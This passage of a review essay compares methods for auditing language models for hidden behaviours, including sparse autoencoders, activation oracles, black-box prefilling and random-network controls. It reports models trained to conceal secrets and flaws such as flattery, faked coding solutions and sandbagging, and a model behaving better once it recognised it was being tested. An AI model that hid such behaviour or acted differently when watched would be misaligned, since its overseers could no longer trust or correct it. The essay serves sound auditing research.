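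Games with human teams are also hard to learn from, because a team that knows the answer can't play again. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team investigated ten models, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). That is too few teams and models to estimate how often any method succeeds, and the researchers tried SAEs only after the team had learned which models were sandbagging. Most later studies use a language model as the investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed.

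### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to act on a secret while denying they had one.

| Model | Secret | Training examples about the secret | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma 2 9B) | A word, such as "gold", that the model hints at but never writes | 300 conversations | The word, in one guess |
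| Side constraint (Llama 3.3 70B) | An extra instruction, which the prompt contains in Base64, a code made of letters and digits | 43,000 | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender (Gemma 2 9B) | Whether the user is a man or a woman | 500 questions | One of two answers |

The auditor was a small language model that read a single exchange with the secret-keeping model, together with the output of one tool. The researchers compared the auditor's success with and without the tool output.

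For the SAE tool, they had to choose which of thousands of latents to show the auditor. They scored each latent $f$ by its average activation over the selected tokens, multiplied by a term that favours rare latents:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $d_f$ is the share of ordinary text on which the latent is active. A latent with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 1.4. One with an average of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9, so the auditor sees it first.

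On ordinary questions, both the SAE and the logit lens raised the auditor's success in most settings. Output from the same tools on the original models, before the secret training, didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except that Llama could already decode some Base64. The improvement therefore came from information about the secrets, not just from giving the auditor more to read.

The harder test used prompts that demanded the secret directly, which the models mostly refused. This test also included black-box attacks. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that its training in secrecy applies mainly when it writes as the assistant. These two attacks gave the auditor a success rate above 90% on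 the side constraint and on gender. The white-box tools also helped, but much less.

One reason is that a model can refuse without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain little trace of it. SAEs were also at a disadvantage because the descriptions of their latents were too broad to identify a particular word, and the auditor did better with lists of single tokens.

No method did well on direct questions to the Taboo models, although prefilling improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor saw only one exchange, so a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special tool. Similarly, *Pando* found that asking models questions matched or beat every white-box method when the models explained their decisions faithfully.

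### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways to show each of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, faking solutions to impossible programming problems and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

Half the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of an assistant showing it. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour, written as reports on fictional tests of the model. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. They trained some using only examples of good concealment, and the rest using a method called KTO, which also penalises examples of confession and made the models harder to catch.

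The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, and in all but one set-up it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if an LLM judge found the true behaviour among them. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools had a plain version, in which the agent wrote the inputs itself, and a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them on the target and returned the results. Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. The agent could also read the findings of Petri, an automated auditor that turns short instructions into long test conversations.

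| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6 |
| None (chat only) | 35.5 |
| The same three tools, plain | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri findings | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and two kinds of steering. On models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate on average by 6.7 points if the model had learned from documents, and changed it by less than a point if it had learned from transcripts. They lowered it on the KTO models, by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts. The average gain across all four groups was roughly zero.

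Steering towards honesty did so badly that it lowers the average for the white-box tools. The other four average 38–39%, a few points above chat alone. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions did best, each beating the chat-only agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four groups.

SAEs had one clear success, on a document-trained model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The chat-only agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The agent with an SAE found it in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. This is not a strong argument for using SAEs in audits, because other tools did better. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion in 15 each. The model was also one of the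 12 on which the researchers had developed and tuned their tools.

Scaffolded text completion, a black-box method, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models, where chat alone succeeded in about a third of runs in the easier group. A model trained on 40,000 documents may well reproduce something like them when it continues raw text, which would reveal the behaviour. A naturally acquired behaviour might leave no such documents to reproduce. On the models trained on transcripts and with KTO, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

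### What a tool reveals and what an agent does with it

A tool can produce the right information without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

Agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often chose words it would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. In the scaffolded tools, a helper model wrote the inputs, which removed this problem and explains why the same technique went from giving no benefit to ranking at the top.

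A noisy tool can draw an agent away from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's findings questioned the target roughly one-third as often as the chat-only agent did, and half of those agents asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so agents followed false leads.

The third reason matters most for SAEs. Recognising that evidence fits a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. On the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who already knows about the faked solutions can see the connection at once, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour.

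This makes it risky to judge auditing tools by whether their output is relevant to the secret, which is how the researchers chose between versions of each tool. A person who knows the secret supplies the missing step without noticing. A fair test has to measure whether an investigator who doesn't know the secret finds it more often with the tool than without it. The gap may also shrink with better investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive model. But an agent that made better use of the SAE would probably make better use of plain prefilling too, so a stronger investigator wouldn't necessarily give the white-box tools an advantage.

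### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The clearest win for a white-box method comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method needs no SAE. It requires the model both before and after the secret training, and ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the secret. They ran both versions on 10,000 texts and, for each of the first five token positions $j$, averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

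$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

They then turned this vector into words, using the logit lens and Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which words the model produces. They also used the vector to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model wrote about baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

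The researchers tested 33 models. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, six to play Taboo, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent used the results to describe each model's training, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it got the general subject right.

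| Agent | Questions allowed | General subject found (% of models) | Grade of 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

Even when it couldn't ask the models anything, the agent with activation differences did far better than the chat-only agent. Minder and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the chat-only agent the models' normal answers to the 20 prompts they had used for steering.

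But the chat-only agent didn't have the black-box tools that did best in *AuditBench*. Most of the 33 models had been trained on synthetic documents, and scaffolded text completion later worked well on models trained that way. The two studies used different models, behaviours and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. The missing comparison is between an agent with activation differences and an agent with scaffolded text completion, on the same models.

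Minder and colleagues were wary of how easily they had succeeded and investigated why. They suspected overfitting, because every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents, as they expected, but made two of the three they tested better at predicting ordinary text.

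When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces faded. One unrelated document for every ten relevant ones made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2. For some models, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that training was meant to create. Cywiński and colleagues had run into the same problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations and white-box tools looked unrealistically strong on Taboo. They later added ten unrelated examples for each relevant one.

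### Descriptions of activations in words

An SAE gives the auditor a list of labelled latents to interpret, whereas several newer methods have a language model describe the activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, a model plays Taboo with the word "tree", and the oracle identifies both the game and the word.

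Natural language autoencoders go further by learning without labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. A verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a passage of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|_2^2$$

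where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. This is the same reconstruction loss that an SAE uses, but with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction to the method, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve along with the reconstructions.

The right baseline for these methods is a language model that reads only the original input text. Suppose the target model reads "Paris is lovely in spring" and the verbalizer reports that the activations concern France. The report is true, but a model that had read only the sentence could have written it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a verbalizer can do well in evaluations by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that text, a problem known as text inversion. Its answers will be right without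 revealing anything about the target's internal processing.

A description might get a good reconstruction score just by paraphrasing the text closely, because the target model computed its activations from that text. A description can also identify a vector uniquely without being a good account of what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an earlier method of this family picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

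Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the input-only control on two earlier methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT). LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a verbalizer on question-and-answer data. The task was to name facts connected to the input, such as the currency of a country. The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact.

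| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One token's activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input-only baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched LIT on one model and beat it on the other. The researchers also tested text inversion directly by training a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then giving the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama's average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer.

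These results show that the benchmark could be solved without activations, but a verbalizer might still be useful where the answer isn't in the text. Li and colleagues therefore trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that the targets learned facts that the verbalizer hadn't. The table shows how often each method named a person's country correctly.

| Method | Country fits the name | Countries shuffled | Invented countries |
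|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Input-only baseline | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

LIT seemed to work well when a person's name gave a clue to the country, and failed when it didn't. In a reverse test, only the verbalizer learned about the invented people, not the target. LIT still named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time. Those answers came from the verbalizer's knowledge but were presented as the target's, which is a serious fault in an auditing tool.

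Li and colleagues used older verbalizers and models with 8 billion parameters, and newer methods do better in one important case. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a monitor that reads activations can beat one that reads the transcript only where the activations contain something the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. The Taboo models meet that condition. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three Taboo models made from the same base model and applied the same verbalizer to each, and the verbalizer named a different word for each model. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was the same.

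The verbalizer in that test was trained only on the original model, before any Taboo training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that such a verbalizer can be reused on lightly fine-tuned models, with a noticeable loss of quality only on the largest. Reuse matters because training a new verbalizer for every model would cost more than most audits. The method recovered the secret word for most Taboo models when applied to the difference between each model and its original.

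That is real evidence that verbalizers can read something out of the activations that isn't in the text, but weaker evidence that an auditor needs them. Minder and colleagues found that agents with only chat access did very well on their Taboo models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing the game. On models trained on bad advice, *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that its method beat a black-box baseline but not the best methods for comparing two models. In *AuditBench*, scaffolded prompting outperformed activation oracles.

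Developers nevertheless use natural language autoencoders in audits before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) begins to build evaluations around the tasks that auditors perform. It also adds training to reduce unsupported claims, the fault that Li and colleagues found in the earlier methods.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

All the success rates above come from planted secrets. Evidence on white-box tools suggests that secrets planted by narrow training are easier to find than natural ones would be. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they compared a narrowly trained chatbot with the raw model it was built from, the narrow training still stood out from everything else the model had learned since. A flaw that emerged from a varied mixture of training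 data would probably leave much fainter traces.

How a behaviour is planted also affects how well black-box tools find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical settings. The more often a model stated its bias in words, the more often a black-box audit found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A high score for prompting can therefore mean that the test's builders trained the model to talk about its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* gives similar evidence. Averaged over all the tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on its easiest group of models and 22.2% on its hardest.

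*Would This Change Your Answer?* provides the most direct evidence on natural behaviour. In its experiments, tools that had helped on planted behaviours didn't help agents predict how ordinary models would respond to edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a benefit measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a secret, so their result doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume the benefit transfers.

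Natural behaviours may in one respect be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. The *AuditBench* agent found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the models, because they showed these habits in ordinary answers. A flaw that a developer hasn't noticed may be just as easy to find for anyone who asks the right question. The worrying case is a model that conceals a flaw that no researcher taught it to hide, and there is no collection of such models, with known flaws, for comparing the tools.

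## Is the effect specific? Random directions and untrained networks

When nobody knows what a model is hiding, researchers can't score a tool against the right answer, but they can check whether it gives much the same output on a model with nothing to find. Cywiński and colleagues did this by running their tools on models that had not yet learned a secret.

Suppose that amplifying an SAE latent labeled "anger" makes a model rude. The latent may represent anger, or the model may become rude whenever something disturbs its activations that strongly. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can repeat the experiment with a random direction in place of the latent's. If the model becomes just as rude, the label doesn't explain the rudeness. Comparing the latent with a prompt wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the prompt could do better or worse under either one. Researchers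 can run similar controls by randomizing all of an SAE's latents or the model's weights.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and others used random weights to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognize birds, so if its map still highlights the bird, the map must come largely from the image itself.

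Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another version, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. They trained a TopK autoencoder on each network's activations and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a description, they showed Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked it to use the description to identify the passages where the marked tokens activate the latent.

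On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. On the smallest model, the randomised networks scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

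That exception suggests an explanation. A randomised network normally still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the word "Tuesday", so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday" although the network has learned nothing. Random layers needn't destroy this structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of the same few items with different directions. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make some inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

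They did find a difference that the description scores had missed. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise like this. A latent for a single word is easy to describe, so its good score isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

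Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score doesn't prove that an SAE has captured something the network learned in training. Their control, an SAE trained on a randomised network, would also be useful in text analysis, where supporters value SAEs for finding concepts that a word count would miss. If that SAE found the same differences between two chatbots as an SAE trained on the real network, a word count might have been enough.

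### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In a hypothetical analysis of 10,000 regions, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each would produce about ten false alarms.

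Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

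Their remedy is a statistical test. The researcher picks a number that measures how well the explanation works, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network ($T_{\text{obs}}$). Then the researcher randomises the network $B$ times, applies the same method to each copy, and computes the same number ($T_b$). The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

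The added 1s count the trained network as one of the candidates, so the p-value can never be zero.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised copies each time. Probes for film-review sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on randomised copies only in the middle layers. Probes trained on a small Pythia model to predict the locations of places did clearly better than those on randomised copies by the final layers, though the raw token vectors already contained some location information.

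The sentiment result is less damning than it sounds because the test used only 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or 0.048, so a probe could pass at the usual threshold of 0.05 only by beating all 20. A single match would raise the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a test with several hundred copies might have detected it.

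Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If a network has two pathways that can each produce some behaviour alone, a diagram of either one will reproduce the behaviour, and a researcher could publish either as the mechanism. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't reveal this problem, because both pathways are real.

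They propose that researchers state in advance which questions $q$ an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors $D$. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the smallest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\,D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\,\big]$$

Researchers would also report how many other explanations do about as well, much as they report a confidence interval for a clinical trial. Many repurposing claims are modest enough to avoid the problem of competing explanations. For example, we can measure whether an SAE probe detects harmful requests on a given test, even if several latents could each plausibly be the model's concept of harm.

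### Random dictionaries

Randomising the network tests whether a finding depends on what the model learned. Researchers can also keep the model intact and randomise parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after an experiment on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were far more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and a TopK autoencoder recovered 43%.

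For real activations, the researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and trained handicapped versions on the same data. The table shows results for one SAE design, averaged over three runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent, where guessing gives 0.5. For the editing score, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". This should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

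| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | Each latent's direction | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction, which may move a little | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each latent responds to | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Neither random version of the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. They report that the random versions match it, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but the 0.69 is from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

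The right control also depends on the use. A probe uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, so the frozen encoder is the fair random control for detection. Its best latent scored 0.638, achieving just over 60% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this high score to the number of latents, much as with the salmon, because among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen encoder was larger for descriptions. The trained SAE's latents had an average description score of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

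The frozen decoder is the better control for steering, because steering depends on a latent's direction. Its editing score was 0.554, barely above the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing. That baseline is so high because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. At layer 19 the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so the random versions that came close to it there also failed.

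The soft-frozen decoder did well everywhere except in probing, but it is less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction that does so can still have a similarity of up to

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any concept at right angles to the starting point. Two arbitrary directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen latents therefore had plenty of room to learn. Some of the doubt about SAEs survives this objection, though. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a similarity of at most 0.31, the editing score dropped only to 0.681.

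They describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. If a new SAE design clearly beat all three handicapped versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned something real. Each version took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the control needs little compute at this scale.

### Random directions in steering

For steering, the usual control is a random direction with the same length as the real one. Say a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to a model's activations and finds that some share of its answers become rude. The researcher draws a vector $g$ of random numbers from a normal distribution and rescales it:

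$$r = \|v\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The researcher then adds $\alpha r$ at the same layer, on the same prompts, and counts the rude answers again. The random vector $r$ has to be as long as the real direction, because adding a longer vector changes the output more. If $r$ were shorter, almost any real direction would look special.

Suppose the researcher repeats this with 100 random directions, and 2 of them produce at least as many rude answers as $v$. Using Méloux and colleagues' formula,

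$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + 2}{100 + 1} = \frac{3}{101} \approx 0.03$$

If $v$ were no different from a random direction, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101, so it would land in the top three with probability 3/101. This holds only if the researcher didn't choose $v$ because of its effect. Someone who tries ten useless latents and reports the best has a chance of $1 - (98/101)^{10}$, or 26%, of getting a p-value this low.

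A direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions is also a weak baseline, since it hardly overlaps with anything the model uses. The choice of distribution seems to matter, as Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen random decoders explained 43% of the variance when the directions were drawn uniformly and 57% when they followed the spread of real activations. A stricter steering control would use random directions that follow this spread, or other latents from the same SAE. If $v$ is a difference in class means, the researcher can shuffle the labels, recompute the difference and rescale it.

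These controls matter most when a prompt might spoil the test, which is when the case for steering is strongest. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

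The rise has at least two possible explanations. The vector may have stopped the model from recognising the tests, which would reveal how it behaves when it doesn't recognise them, or the intervention may have damaged the model, which sometimes causes bad behaviour. Random directions of equal length can distinguish between these explanations. If they leave the rate at 0%, general damage is an unlikely explanation, and if several of them also raise it to 8%, the rise is little evidence about evaluation awareness.

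A vector for "this is a test" may also contain some general caution or suspicion of the user, and a model with less caution might misbehave whether or not it recognised the test. A clean result with random directions wouldn't rule this out, because they don't contain caution either. Researchers would need to compare the vector with vectors for caution and suspicion built in the same way. The 8% is also a doubtful estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It would be too low if the steered model still recognised some tests, and too high if the vector removed more than test recognition.

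### Trying to falsify "reasoning" features

A latent can do far better than a random direction and still have the wrong label. Several groups had reported SAE latents for reasoning, found by comparing worked solutions with other text. Worked solutions contain more reasoning, but also more words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two the latents detect.

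Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). They then found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into the web text. In each combination, this made 45% to 90% of the latents at least slightly more active ($d \ge 0.2$). In the 14 combinations the paper covers in most detail, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect ($d \ge 0.8$). They tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response, so these shares are somewhat higher than any single method would give.

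Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to fool 248 of the latents that had not responded. For each latent, Gemini guessed what it detects, wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text to suppress its activation. The non-reasoning text succeeded if the latent reached half its maximum activation on real reasoning, and the paraphrase succeeded if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per latent. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

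Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might prefer such cues. They model a reasoning activation as a fixed part, for a recurring word like "wait", plus a part that varies with how each solution is phrased:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $g$ is spread randomly over many directions at right angles to $v_1$. Under the L1 penalty, training shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and 400 directions for $g$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Each of the 400 other coordinates has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, below the cutoff of 0.1, so most of them become zero. By Ma and colleagues' bound, the SAE keeps at most 5.4% of the squared length of the varied part on average, compared with 81% for the cue. The model is idealised, but it gives a reason to expect SAEs to learn latents for words rather than the latents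 for reasoning that researchers hoped to find.

The experiments are good evidence that comparing two kinds of text isn't enough to justify the label "reasoning". The result of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because we don't know whether any latent could have passed. A capable language model with ten attempts might defeat even the best detector of any concept. Running the same attack on a latent with an uncontroversial meaning, such as the Arabic script latent from Bricken and colleagues, would show how demanding the test is. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents, since a model could spread its reasoning over many.

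A smaller experiment shows why steering results need a random direction for comparison. They amplified three of the supposed reasoning latents in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, depending on the latent. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers. The table compares these scores only with the unsteered model's, so we can't tell whether an equally large push in any direction would have done the same.

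### Why passing is not winning

A random control applies the same method to a random direction or an untrained network. Passing it shows that the chosen latent or trained network produces an effect that an arbitrary one does not. It doesn't show that the method was needed, which has to be tested against a baseline that does the same task with a different method.

SHIFT easily beat its random control, but deleting gendered words worked about as well. Steering can also beat a random control without beating a simple baseline. With invented numbers, suppose a model mentions baseball in 2% of its answers when steered with a random direction, 30% when steered with a baseball latent, and 80% when prompted to. The latent could beat each of 100 random directions, for a p-value of 1/101, and still be 50 points behind the prompt. SAE latents also trailed prompting on AxBench.

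If random latents detect a concept as well as trained ones, the trained latents' success does not support the claim that the SAE found the model's own concepts. This may not matter to a company that only wants a working detector, but random latents are then another simple baseline that the trained SAE has failed to beat.

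## Uses for which no baseline comparison has been found

Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs as discovery tools mainly on the success of HypotheSAEs, which its inventors tested against several rivals, and of attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how a language model arrives at an answer. They also mention smaller successes with protein models, human preferences and new versions of a model. Even if all these findings are true, a researcher can't tell from them whether to use an SAE or something simpler.

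### Tracing a model's steps

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each token separately. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a relative of the SAE, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. (Peng and colleagues count both as SAEs.) In the cross-layer version, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

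$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the values of the latents at layer $\ell'$.

To study one prompt, the researchers put the latents in place of the MLPs, hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. The effect of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is then the value of $s$ times the weight of the connection, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these effects:

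$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The latents are the nodes of the graph and the effects are its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, which removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then manually group the remaining latents by meaning.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 30 million latents. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced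 the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

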